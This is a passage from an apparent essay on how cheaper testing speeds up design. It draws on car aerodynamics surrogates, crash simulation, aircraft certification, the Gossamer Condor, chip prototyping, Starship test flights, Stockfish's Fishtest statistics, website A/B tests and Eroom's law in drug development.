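| Networks' training | Test cars | Pressure error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 436 simulations | Original type | 4–28% |
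| Original 436 simulations | Four other collections | 58–204% |
| The same, plus ten simulations of the new type | Four other collections | 8–49% |

Ten new simulations helped a great deal, but the earlier training often did not. In 23 of 40 comparisons, a fresh network trained on the ten alone predicted pressure or surface friction better than one that had also had the earlier training. The extra training also made the networks less accurate on the cars they were first trained on. Transolver's error on its original cars rose from 4% to 35% after training on one new collection, though mixing in selected old simulations kept it to about 10%. The need for new data with each new design is a major obstacle to using these networks, according to *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026).

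A model can predict pressure accurately and still rank designs poorly. In one comparison by Nerrise and colleagues, starting from a trained network rather than an untrained one reduced the errors in pressure and friction but nearly tripled the error in drag. Small differences in drag matter to designers. Mercedes-Benz estimates that lowering an electric car's drag coefficient by 0.01, a change of only 4% for a car with a coefficient of 0.25, adds about 2.5% to its long-distance range.

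Both groups measured error against CFD, so the networks' errors are added to the solver's. Suppose a network's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with CFD, and CFD has a fidelity of 0.9. If the two errors are unrelated, the network's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By the best-of-n formula, choosing from 10,000 candidates with the network still gains about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 from choosing among 100 with CFD. But this assumes that the network stays as accurate across all 10,000, and its scores are likely to be wrong for the most original candidates.

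Learned crash models are at an earlier stage. In *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025), Nabian and Chavare trained networks on 150 simulations of a car's bare body and found that the networks captured the overall deformation "with reasonable fidelity". *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) reports cutting the time to evaluate a full car's sideways impact with a pole from hours to seconds. One difficulty is that parts that start far apart collide during the crash, so the network must track new contacts. Finite-element simulation remains the standard tool, according to *BAT-NO* (2026), a paper on one of the learned alternatives.

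### Certification and the length of a programme

Regulators have accepted simulation much more slowly than designers have. Norris, writing for the engineering association NAFEMS, says that by about 2000 BMW had taken a lead in crash simulation accurate enough to replace physical tests. But it was 2026 before BMW Group announced that Germany's motor transport authority had recognised its simulations as equivalent to certain physical approval tests, after an audit by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. BMW says it was the first carmaker to achieve this in Germany. Other approval tests still require a real car.

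Boeing certified the 787 on the principle of "analysis supported by test", a Boeing vice president told Air & Space. The wings had to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, and Boeing tested a full-scale section of the wing's main structure until it broke. In 2008, Ball described certification by simulation as a future development, and Slotnick (2021), in *Advancing CFD Vision 2030*, still listed it as a field for joint research.

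Simulation has not visibly shortened Boeing's programmes. The 767 took about four years from launch in 1978 to its first passenger service, and the 777 took under five from 1990. The 787 took more than seven years from 2004, largely because of trouble with suppliers and manufacturing. Boeing launched the 777X in 2013, and in late 2025 it postponed the first delivery to 2027 after problems with the engines and certification. These programmes might have taken longer without CFD, but wing design clearly did not cause the delays.

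The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, which Ball used to explain why adding processors speeds up some programs more than others:

total time = fixed time + remaining time / speed-up

If simulation can make ten months of an eleven-month job very much faster, the whole job takes little more than one month, but if it can speed up only one month of the work, the job still takes at least ten.

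Boeing used much of the saving to examine each design more thoroughly. Its engineers considered six or seven load cases for the 707 in the 1950s and thousands by 2009. They also aimed for a large improvement in each new aircraft. For the 787, Ball gave a 20% cut in fuel use, which came from engines and lighter materials as well as aerodynamics. Cheap simulation can improve each new airliner, but how often new ones appear depends on the slower work of building and certifying them.

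## Cheap prototypes in human-powered flight and chip design

Boeing and BMW made testing cheaper by replacing real wings and cars with calculations. Designers can also make the prototype itself so cheap to build, alter and repair that they can keep breaking it. The best-known example is the Gossamer Condor, a pedal-powered aircraft that won a prize in 1977 after other teams had failed for eighteen years. Computer chips are a useful comparison because engineers can put similar circuits on a chip they can change in minutes or on one they can't change.

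### The Kremer Prize

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 to any British subject who could fly a one-mile figure of eight under human power. He later doubled the prize and opened it to all countries, then raised it to £50,000, according to Model Aviation's *Gossamer Condor*. The course went around two pylons half a mile apart, with a ten-foot bar to clear at the start and finish, so the pilot had to turn both left and right and could not just skim the ground, where a wing needs less power. The flight also had to last minutes. In an MIT lecture, *Human-Powered Flight* (MacCready and Langford, 1998), the engineer Paul MacCready explained that a person can produce one and a half horsepower for a few seconds, but only a third to half a horsepower for much longer.

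About a dozen human-powered aircraft preceded MacCready's. Some flew well in a straight line, but none could get around the course, and attempts to turn often ended in a crash. Because so little power was available, their designers concentrated on reducing drag and built long, slender wings like those of competition gliders. Lambie (1978), one of MacCready's builders, reports in the memoir *Gossamer Condor* that earlier analysts thought such an aircraft had to glide at least 30 feet forward for every foot of height it lost. That takes a very smooth wing, with a stiff covering and many closely spaced ribs, which adds weight and leaves more to rebuild after a crash. MacCready said that the English teams needed about six months to repair an aircraft, but the figure is approximate because he was describing his rivals from memory.

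### Large, light and easy to break

MacCready, a champion glider pilot in California, entered because he owed about $100,000 on a relative's failed business and the prize was worth about that much. In the summer of 1976 he saw another way to reduce the power. For level flight, ignoring losses in the propeller,

power = weight × speed / glide ratio

where the glide ratio is the distance travelled forward for each foot of height lost. The English teams had tried to raise the glide ratio, whereas MacCready lowered the speed. By the lift formula that the Wrights used, a hang glider made three times as large in span and in depth from front to back has nine times the area and can carry the same weight at a third of the speed. With the same glide ratio, it needs a third of the power. In a 2003 oral history, MacCready put the power for a hang glider with a thirty-foot span at about 1.25 horsepower.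 One with a ninety-foot span would need about 0.4, which a good cyclist can keep up for several minutes.

This works only if the larger aircraft weighs no more than the small one. In an Academy of Achievement interview, *Paul B. MacCready, Ph.D*, MacCready explains that he managed this by leaving out the usual safety margin. The Condor would fly at ten miles an hour, ten feet above the ground, so a break was unlikely to hurt anyone. That made the aircraft easy to test, and it also let him brace it with thin piano wire instead of cables. The result had a span of 96 feet but weighed only 50 to 70 pounds.

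A frame of aluminium tubes, wire and plastic film was also quick to mend. When a tube broke in a bad landing, the team could tape a broom handle in its place and fly again within five minutes. A few weeks before the prize flight, the wake of a crop-dusting plane snapped the wing's main spar. Lambie thought the damage would take a few hours to fix, while *Pedaling Through The Sky* puts the repair at a few days. Rebuilding and refitting an entire wing took two weeks.

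### Hundreds of flights

Most of the dates below come from a 1980 case study by team member James Burke, reprinted in SoarTech (1987). The exact time of the prize flight comes from Smithsonian Magazine's *Happy Anniversary*.

| Date | Aircraft | Notable flight |
|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Frame and wing, with no propeller | Lifted while the team walked it along on ropes |
| December 1976 | First powered version | 40 seconds |
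| January 1977 | First powered version | 2½ minutes |
| Spring 1977 | Redesigned version | 5 minutes |
| 23 August 1977 | Redesigned version, with new wing and controls | 7 minutes 27.5 seconds, winning the prize |

MacCready estimated that the first powered version made 150 flights in two or three months, although the air was usually calm enough for only half an hour a day. A team that needed six months of repairs after every flight would have taken 75 years to make 150 flights. The total number of flights in the whole project is uncertain. Burke wrote of "hundreds of flights and many crashes". All-Aero's *Gossamer Condor II* (2025) reports more than 430 flights by the summer of 1977, but lists the prize flight that August as the 223rd.

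By Paul MacCready's own account, his team made only one Gossamer Condor. They altered it constantly and redesigned it thoroughly once, in early 1977. Popular accounts exaggerate how quickly the team went through planes. Signal v. Noise's *How nature and naiveté helped Paul MacCready build a human-powered airplane* says he sometimes flew "three or four different planes in a single day".

The team rarely rejected an idea before testing it. Someone who wanted to try one built it in a corner of the hangar from scrap from the last crash. They tried new propellers, a sail above the wing, rudders at the wingtips and a tail behind the wing, and discarded most of them. MacCready sometimes threw out parts that had taken days to make.

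These trials did not solve the problem of turning. When the pilot worked the controls, the aircraft either kept going straight or slid sideways to the ground. A computer analysis also showed that the controls would not work, but it did not provide a remedy. MacCready suspected the cause was apparent mass, the air that a wing has to push aside when it rolls or changes speed. This air weighs little compared with an ordinary aeroplane, but for the Condor Lambie put it at about 600 pounds, against 220 for the aircraft and pilot together. MacCready glued together a balsa model with a three-foot span and pushed it around his swimming pool, since water is about 800 times as dense as air and exaggerates the effect. Within five minutes this test gave him the main answer that trials of the full-size aircraft had not, which was to make the wingtips much narrower.

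The pilot also had to twist the wing in the opposite direction from normal. In a tight turn the Condor's outer wingtip moved almost twice as fast as the inner one, so the inner wing needed a steeper angle to produce enough lift, and the extra drag there helped turn the aircraft. Lambie recalled suggesting this after watching a slow glider, but MacCready recalled finding it by calculation and said he should have done the calculation before building anything. If he was right, a short calculation could have replaced some of the cheap trials.

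The Condor's success is evidence that cheaper tests speed up design, but it does not show how much they contributed. Burke called the quick repairs and the slow flight the keys to success, and both came from the same wire-braced structure. The English aircraft might still have needed more power than a person could give even if they had been easy to mend, while the Condor's team might well have been stuck on the turning problem for years if their aircraft had taken six months to mend. MacCready also had calm weather, a very large hangar and an exceptional cyclist, Bryan Allen, as pilot.

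### When chip designers stop simulating

The circuit in a custom chip can't be changed after the chip is made. If it has a mistake, the designers usually have to pay for another fabrication run and wait weeks or months for it. A reprogrammable chip contains many small ready-made circuits, which the designer connects by loading a file. Once the designer finds a mistake, correcting it takes little extra time or money. Engineers can simulate either kind of circuit on a computer before they try it on a real chip.

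How long should they simulate? Another week is worth its cost if

share of remaining faults found × faults remaining × cost of a fault found later > cost of the week

In a hypothetical chip project, the first draft of the design has 100 faults. Each week of simulation costs $10,000 and finds a fifth of the remaining faults. Each fault that reaches a custom chip costs $500,000 for a new production run, compared with $5,000 in engineers' time if the chip is reprogrammable.

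| | Custom chip | Reprogrammable chip |
|---|---|---|
| Best length of simulation | 31 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Faults left, on average | 0.1 | 9 |
| Expected total cost | $360,000 | $153,000 |

The best plan for the reprogrammable chip is to build a prototype that will almost certainly fail. If the custom-chip team also stopped simulating after 11 weeks, its nine remaining faults could cost over $4 million, though one run would probably reveal several at once. If the reprogrammable-chip team simulated for 31 weeks, it would spend twice as much as necessary. Each team's method suits the price of its trials, so neither is simply more careful or more modern than the other.

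The cost of testing also affects when designers decide what the product must do. A simulation checks a circuit against its specification, the written list of requirements, so it can't show whether the customer needs something else. In the example, the team with the reprogrammable chip has a working prototype to show after 11 weeks and can still change the requirements cheaply. The other team has to settle the requirements early, because a late change would mean repeating months of checks and perhaps a fabrication run. It therefore has more reason to analyse them at the start.

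Stefan Thomke, one of Loch's co-authors, studied how chip designers chose between simulation and prototyping. Thomke (1998), in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products*, treats the two as modes of running the same experiment. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998), reports that designers often chose badly. Some moved to prototypes too early only because the time set aside for simulation had run out. The simulation and prototyping staff were also biased and competed with each other. So cheaper trials may not change how a firm works until its managers change the schedule and the division of labour.

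Those observations describe designers' habits and do not measure how much effort a cheap prototype saves. Comparing the person-months spent on projects with each type of chip could give a biased answer, because teams choose their chips. Custom chips suit products that sell in large numbers or need high speed and low power, and these projects are often larger and harder, so the comparison would overstate the savings from cheap prototypes. It could also understate them, because teams that expect their requirements to keep changing have a good reason to choose reprogrammable chips, and those changes add work. Adjusting for circuit size and team experience would help, but the most convincing comparison would have similar teams design the same circuit with each type of chip.

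### When failure is dangerous or ruinous

MacCready's next project shows how the danger of failure changes a team's methods. Kremer offered £100,000 for a human-powered flight across the English Channel, and the team built a refined version of the Condor, the Gossamer Albatross. A breakage far out at sea could drown the pilot, and the Channel was full of ships, so the team planned for rescue, built three aircraft and tried to make parts fail in controlled tests before the crossing. This cost more than MacCready could pay, so he found a sponsor, the chemical company Du Pont. The aerodynamics were much the same, but the project took about twenty months, compared with a year for the Condor. Allen crossed on 12 June 1979, in two hours and 49 minutes. Some of the extra work was due to the longer distance, but much of it was meant to keep him alive if something failed.

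Rocket companies can avoid that danger by testing without a crew, although each failure still destroys an expensive machine. SpaceX has developed Starship, a two-stage rocket meant to be fully reusable, through test flights that it expects may fail. In October 2024 it first caught a returning booster, the rocket's lower stage, at the launch tower. In early 2025 two flights in a row exploded and dropped wreckage on the Atlantic, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026). The eleventh flight, that October, went largely to plan. SpaceX introduced a redesigned rocket in May 2026. On its second flight, in July, only five of the 13 engines meant to slow the booster fired, according to Sibnet's *SpaceX провела испытательный полет корабля Starship*. The upper stage first reached a stable orbit on 28 September. On the fifteenth flight, in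 November, the tower caught the upper stage after 14 orbits, but the booster was lost over the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026).

SpaceX has spent at least $15 billion of its own money on Starship, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*. That is about $1 billion per test flight, though that money also paid for factories and launch pads. The tests are cheap only relative to SpaceX's budget, and a company with a tenth of the money could not afford to keep losing rockets.

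The method also has to change before people go aboard. NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028, possibly in a Starship. It developed its own Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, through long analysis and ground testing, with only one uncrewed flight, in 2022. The rocket's second flight took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, about fifteen years after the programme began.

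## Chess engines and websites tested by automated trials

Software is far cheaper to test than a rocket, because a computer can run a new version immediately and a failure destroys nothing. Programmers can test a change to a chess program in hundreds of thousands of games, and the owners of a large website can test one on millions of visitors. Both tests come close to measuring the design in actual use, so fidelity is less of a problem than with a wind tunnel. But noise is more of a problem, because most changes to a mature program or website make very little difference.

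### One change to Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program, first released in 2008, that has been among the strongest in the world for more than a decade. Until 2013 one of its founders, Marco Costalba, ran the test games himself, which a developer in the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* called "a real bottleneck". That year Gary Linscott launched Fishtest, a system that distributes the games across volunteers' computers. It began with up to six computers. By July 2024 it had 2,226 testers and 363 developers, according to Chessprogramming Wiki.

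A developer submits a modified version of the program. Volunteers' computers download the old and new versions, play them against each other and upload the results. The server runs a statistical check, described in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, for computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

In December 2025 Stefan Geschwentner proposed a change to how far ahead Stockfish looks in positions where it will probably have to examine every move. The first test used short games, which take about 30 seconds each on one processor core. The new version won 36,860 of the 141,120 games, lost 36,390 and drew the rest, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025). That was just enough to pass. The games would have taken one core seven weeks, but a thousand cores could finish them in about 70 minutes.

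The usual next step is a test with long games, which take about three minutes each according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*. The short games only approximate this test, since a change that helps a quick search may not help a deeper one. Geschwentner's change entered the program on 28 December. Passing does not guarantee acceptance, because the maintainers expect a larger gain from a change that complicates the code, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. The test for a change that only removes code is easier, and checks that the change does no meaningful harm.

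### When to stop playing

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, and a draw counts as half a win, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Between equal players, one extra Elo point raises the expected score by about 0.00144 per game, so a version one point stronger would score about 501.4 out of 1,000. With a standard deviation of 0.35 per game, a fixed-length test needs about 7.8 × (0.35 / 0.00144)², or roughly 460,000 games, to detect this difference reliably. The multiplier is about half of the 16 in Lehr's rule because the versions play each other, which produces one set of games instead of two arms.

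Fishtest reduces this number in two ways. It plays each opening twice, with the versions swapping colours, and scores the two games as a pair. If an opening strongly favours White, each version tends to win once and the advantage cancels out. In a test from February 2026, 6,607 of the 10,712 pairs ended level, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026). Those games had a standard deviation of 0.36 when scored one at a time and the equivalent of 0.22 when scored in pairs. With the lower figure, a fixed test for one Elo point needs about 180,000 games.

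Fishtest also shortens testing by stopping as soon as the result is clear enough. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses. In short games, these are that the change gains nothing and that it gains two points of "normalized Elo", a scale that measures a gain relative to the noise. One normalized point is 1/347 of the standard deviation of a game's score. In the February test, two normalized points equalled about 0.9 ordinary Elo points.

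As results arrive, the server calculates how many times more probable they would be if the change were worth two points than if it were worth nothing. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR. It starts at zero, and the change passes if it reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These bounds are the logarithms of 19 and 1/19, and they limit the chance of passing a worthless change, or failing a two-point one, to about 5% each. The bounds allow for constant checking, whereas someone who kept checking an ordinary significance test and stopped the first time it looked good would accept far too many useless changes.

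The LLR is approximately

LLR = N × g × (m − g/2)

where N is the number of games, m is the measured gain and g is the gain under the second hypothesis, both in standard deviations. Two normalized points make g = 2/347, or 0.00576. In the February test the new version averaged 0.50586 over 21,424 games, so m was 0.00586 / 0.219, or 0.0267. The LLR was therefore 2.94, and the change passed.

Stockfish's documentation treats the LLR as a random walk, which makes it possible to calculate how long a test will last on average.

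| True gain, in normalized Elo | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | about 1 in 7,000 | 59,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 59,000 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 327,000 games. The sequential test is quickest for changes that are clearly good or bad, and slowest for those halfway between the two hypotheses, where a wrong decision does little harm.

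The long games use stricter hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5 points, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. A change with no effect has about a 1.2% chance of passing that test. A change with no effect in either kind of game passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts.

### Ten billion games

By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time. If the average test took between 50,000 and 100,000 games, the volunteers' computers had run between 100,000 and 200,000 tests.

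Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the first twelve months after Fishtest launched and rose to the top of the major rating lists. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim about cheap testing, because the supply of tests grew suddenly while the developers kept working on the same program. Each game still took as much computer time to play, but volunteers now supplied that time. Fishtest also made it easier for new programmers to contribute ideas, so the extra games may not explain all the gain.

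At first, developers tested a change in 16,000 short games and then 60,000 long ones. A test of 16,000 unpaired games can reliably detect only gains of about five Elo points or more. Many useful changes now add about one point, and detecting them takes many more games.

Stockfish's developers announce how much stronger each major version is than the one before. Computer Chess Index (2026), an unofficial rating list, rates the versions under three sets of conditions and shows mostly smaller gains than the developers announced.

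| Version | Announced gain, in Elo | Gain on the rating list |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, June 2023 | up to 50 | 2 to 54 |
| Stockfish 17, September 2024 | up to 46 | 7 to 17 |
| Stockfish 18, January 2026 | up to 46 | 10 to 31 |
| Stockfish 19, September 2026 | up to 44 | |

The announced gains come from matches against the previous major version, while Fishtest selects each change by playing it against the current state of the program. The list uses its own openings and time limits, and differences of a few points on it may be noise. Even so, its results suggest that the gains depend partly on Fishtest's test conditions.

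On the same list, Stockfish gained between 209 and 294 points in the four years to September 2020, and between 135 and 227 in the next five and a half years. The slowdown may be smaller than it appears, because very strong programs draw most games that start from balanced openings, which compresses the differences between their ratings.

Version 12, released in September 2020, brought the largest jump in those years, rating 90 to 168 points above the version released that January. It used a small neural network to judge positions. Fishtest could measure how much the network helped but did not supply the idea, which Stockfish's developers took from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

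The developers had already seen how well neural networks could play. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish 8 by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws, a score equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Four years of mass testing had not led Stockfish's developers to the same method. But small changes continued to add up, and Stockfish 11, the last major version without a neural network, was 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8.

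### Experiments on visitors

Companies use a similar method to improve websites. In an A/B test, software randomly shows some visitors the existing page and others a changed one, then compares the two groups on a measure the company cares about, such as how many people buy something. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was running more than 200 such tests at once by 2013. Microsoft as a whole now runs about 100,000 a year.

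Most of the ideas fail. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected estimates of how many ideas truly improve the chosen measure, and calculated what share of apparent successes would be false if each test had 80% power and the usual 5% significance level.

| Company or product | Ideas that help | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
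| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The companies count success in different ways, so the rates are rough. An example shows why the last column is higher than many people expect. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them help. Tests with 80% power will detect 80 of those. Of the 900 useless ideas, 2.5% will look like significant improvements by chance, which adds about 22 false successes to the 80 real ones. If the tests are too small and have only 20% power, the company finds just 20 of the good ideas, and more than half of its apparent successes are false.

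Kohavi and colleagues examined a claim in a newsletter that a new page had raised the response rate by 337%. The test had only 157 participants, 15 of whom responded. To detect even a 10% improvement reliably, it would have needed 41,642 visitors for each version. A typical successful change to a large website improves the target measure by less than 1%. Detecting a 1% improvement from the same starting point would take a hundred times as many people, or more than four million for each version. Small websites have too few visitors to run such a test, however cheap the software is.

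Large samples do not help if the company measures the wrong thing. Bing usually tested a change for a week, but a company's profits depend on whether people keep using its product for years. If a search engine gave slightly worse answers, people might search more often that week and click on more advertisements, then gradually move to a competitor. A year-long test could reveal this, but the designers would learn from only one round of tests a year. Chess programmers have an easier task because winning the game is the goal and the result arrives within minutes.

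### Rare large successes

A website has a limited number of visitors, so its owners must choose between testing a few ideas precisely and testing many ideas roughly. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, showed that the better choice depends on how often very large successes occur. If nearly all ideas have small effects, a small test is almost worthless because noise hides them, so the owners should run a few large tests. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, even a small test will find them, so the owners should test as many ideas as they can.

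They examined about 1,505 tests at Bing, which averaged 20 million visitors each. The effects followed a curve with very fat tails, meaning that extreme results were much more common than on a normal curve. The middle of their range of estimates implies that testing 100 times as many ideas makes the best one about 20 times as valuable, compared with about one and a half times in the earlier example of a normal curve. According to the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, their later paper found that the top 2% of Bing's ideas produced 74.8% of its gains.

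Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary. Testing the ideas that Bing's staff rejected beforehand would have raised the number of tests by 20%, and the researchers expected the gains to rise almost in proportion. That assumes the rejected ideas were about as likely to succeed as the others. Their estimate of how often ideas have very large effects also rests on a few extreme results, which are the most likely to come from data errors.

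Kohavi and colleagues warn against small tests, while Azevedo and colleagues recommend running more of them. Alex Deng worked on both papers, and their advice is compatible if a company that runs small tests adopts only the changes with outstanding results and repeats any test with a surprising result. Even a small test at Bing would involve millions of people, so Azevedo and colleagues' finding gives little support to a website that tests its ideas on a few hundred.

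### What cheap testing did to start-ups

If cheap tests speed up design, companies that adopt A/B testing should improve faster than those that do not. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed 35,000 start-ups from 2015 to 2018. Those that adopted testing software received 11% more page views and introduced new products at a 9% to 18% higher rate. The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports a much larger improvement of 30% to 100% after a year of use.

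The change from 11% to at least 30% suggests that the result depends heavily on the method of analysis. The start-ups also chose whether to use the software, and better-run companies may have been more likely to adopt it. The researchers doubt that testing small changes to a page could have produced such a large effect. They think the successful companies used tests as part of a broader habit of trying ideas and abandoning bad ones.

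Fewer than 17% of the start-ups used the software at any time in the study, even though it was cheap. Those with experienced managers appeared to benefit most, which Koning and colleagues attribute partly to better ideas. Cheap testing may also encourage people to propose more ideas. An engineering director at Blue Apron, a meal-delivery company, said that before it had a testing system, one or two teams ran a test or two each quarter. Afterwards, every product team ran tests, and at least ten tests were live at any moment.

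Cloud services made it cheaper to try out an entire company. From the mid-2000s, a start-up could rent computers over the internet by the hour instead of buying its own before it had any customers. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that as new technology made starting a business cheaper, investors began to give small amounts of money to more start-ups, supervise them less and abandon more of them, an approach known as "spray and pray". An earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), reported that the pattern was strongest in the industries where technology had cut the cost of starting up, which makes a general change of fashion among investors a less likely explanation.

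Investors also changed what they funded, so a larger share of innovation went to products whose prospects became clear quickly and cheaply, and a smaller share to complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. Cheap tests in one field can therefore draw money away from others, and this shift may explain part of the difference in their rates of progress.

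## Drug development and Eroom's law

A website's owners can test a change on real users in a week, but a drug company needs about ten years of human trials and review to win approval for a medicine. New drugs have become more expensive to develop since the 1950s, even though the earlier laboratory tests on proteins and cells have become far cheaper. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the pattern Eroom's law, with "Eroom" being "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips over much of the same period.

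Estimates of the total fall differ mostly because of rounding. The 2012 paper put it at about 80-fold, while Scannell and Bosley later wrote "nearly 100 fold" for the years from 1950 to 2010. Halving every nine years over those sixty years gives a 102-fold fall. An 80-fold fall means halving every nine and a half years, which is still "about every nine". By 2010 the average new drug took $2.17 billion of research spending, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The figure for 1950 would be $20 to $30 million in the same money.

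Eroom's law describes the rising cost of developing each new drug. The number of drugs approved still held at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 because companies kept raising their budgets, according to *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an OECD essay also by Scannell.

### Cheaper laboratory tools

Scannell and Bosley list how much the industry's tools improved over the same period. Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules together, increased the number of molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Finding a protein's three-dimensional shape with X-rays takes at most a thousandth of the labour it took fifty years earlier. Automated screening has cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein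 tenfold since the mid-1990s.

All of these tools help researchers find or test candidates before human trials. The best-of-n formula predicts only a modest gain from testing more candidates, but not a loss. Either something else became much more expensive, or the cheap tests poorly predicted what happens in patients.

### From the laboratory to Phase III

A typical project begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe contributes to a disease. They screen a collection of compounds for any that act on the target, and chemists modify the best ones. The team then tests the modified compounds in cells and animals to see whether they work as intended and whether they are toxic. A compound that passes can enter human trials, which have three phases.

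| Stage | What it tests | Average cost | Average length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers | $25 million | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | First signs of benefit, often in one or two hundred patients | $59 million | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Benefit and side effects against a placebo or existing drug, often in thousands of patients | $255 million | 3.3 years | 58% |
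| Review | The regulator examines the results | | 1.3 years | 91% |

The lengths and success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, and cover 2011 to 2020. The costs, in 2013 dollars, are estimates published in 2016 by the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen. Outsiders cannot check the estimates because they rest on confidential data from ten companies.

Multiplying the four success rates gives 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 drugs that enter Phase I. The research firm IQVIA Institute reported a combined rate of 10.8% for 2023, the highest since 2018, in *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023*. That rate reflects the phases companies completed in a single year, so it varies more from year to year than a ten-year average does.

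For each approval, a company must on average test 12.7 drugs in Phase I, 6.6 in Phase II and 1.9 in Phase III, at a total cost of about $1.2 billion. Trials of the successful drug account for $339 million of that, and the rest is spent on drugs that fail. Phase II has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients.

Human trials are slow as well as expensive. A team that waited for one drug's approval before designing the next would complete about one round of design a decade. Drug companies therefore rely on surrogates for almost all their choices between candidates, and use human trials mainly to check the few that remain.

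### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four main causes for the decline. The first, the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to compete with every good old one. New songs would similarly be hard to sell if everyone could get the Beatles' records for free and never tired of them. When a drug's patent expires, other companies sell copies, called generics, often for about a tenth of the price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90%, according to the OECD.

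This problem mainly concerns the value of a new drug, but it also makes testing more expensive. A new drug usually beats a good existing drug by less than it would beat a placebo, and by Lehr's rule a trial needs four times as many patients to detect half the difference.

The second cause is the "cautious regulator" problem, which directly affects the cost of testing. Each time a drug harms people, regulators tend to demand more evidence, and they rarely relax the rules afterwards. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Before then, doctors could try new compounds on patients with little delay. The OECD essay says this may have been very productive, but people would find it horrifying today.

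The third cause, the "throw money at it" tendency, has little to do with testing. Companies that had profited from research hired more scientists and started more projects, partly because the first drug of its kind could earn so much. If the extra spending produced few extra drugs, the cost per drug rose even if the cost of each test stayed the same.

The fourth is the "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies came to believe that knowing a disease's molecular biology, and screening huge numbers of compounds against one protein, would produce more successful drugs than older methods such as trying compounds on sick animals. The new screens were cheaper per compound, so this explanation concerns the fidelity of the tests rather than their cost. It is the one Scannell later developed mathematically.

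### How a small change in validity can outweigh a larger screen

Scannell and Bosley model drug research as a search for rare good candidates. Each candidate has two numbers, its score on a screen and its true usefulness in patients. Both follow normal curves, and their correlation is the screen's predictive validity, the drug researchers' name for fidelity. The company continues with a candidate if its score exceeds a threshold. The candidate is a good drug if its true usefulness exceeds a second threshold, which very few reach. The model then calculates

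share of good drugs = P(high score and truly useful) / P(high score)

where P means the probability for a candidate picked at random. A stricter threshold on the screen raises this share, but it also requires more testing. If only the top thousandth of candidates pass, the company has to screen about a thousand to find one. The number screened per pass therefore measures both how strict the company is and how much testing it can afford.

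The table below applies the model to a case where one candidate in 1,000 is a good drug. It gives the share of good drugs among the candidates that pass.

| Screened for each one that passes | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 11% | 24% | 44% |

At a validity of 0.2, screening ten thousand times as many candidates raises the share of good drugs from 0.5% to only 1.6%. A company with a poor screen therefore gains little from making it faster. At a validity of 0.6, the same increase raises the share from 3.5% to 44%, so large-scale screening is very useful once the screen is good.

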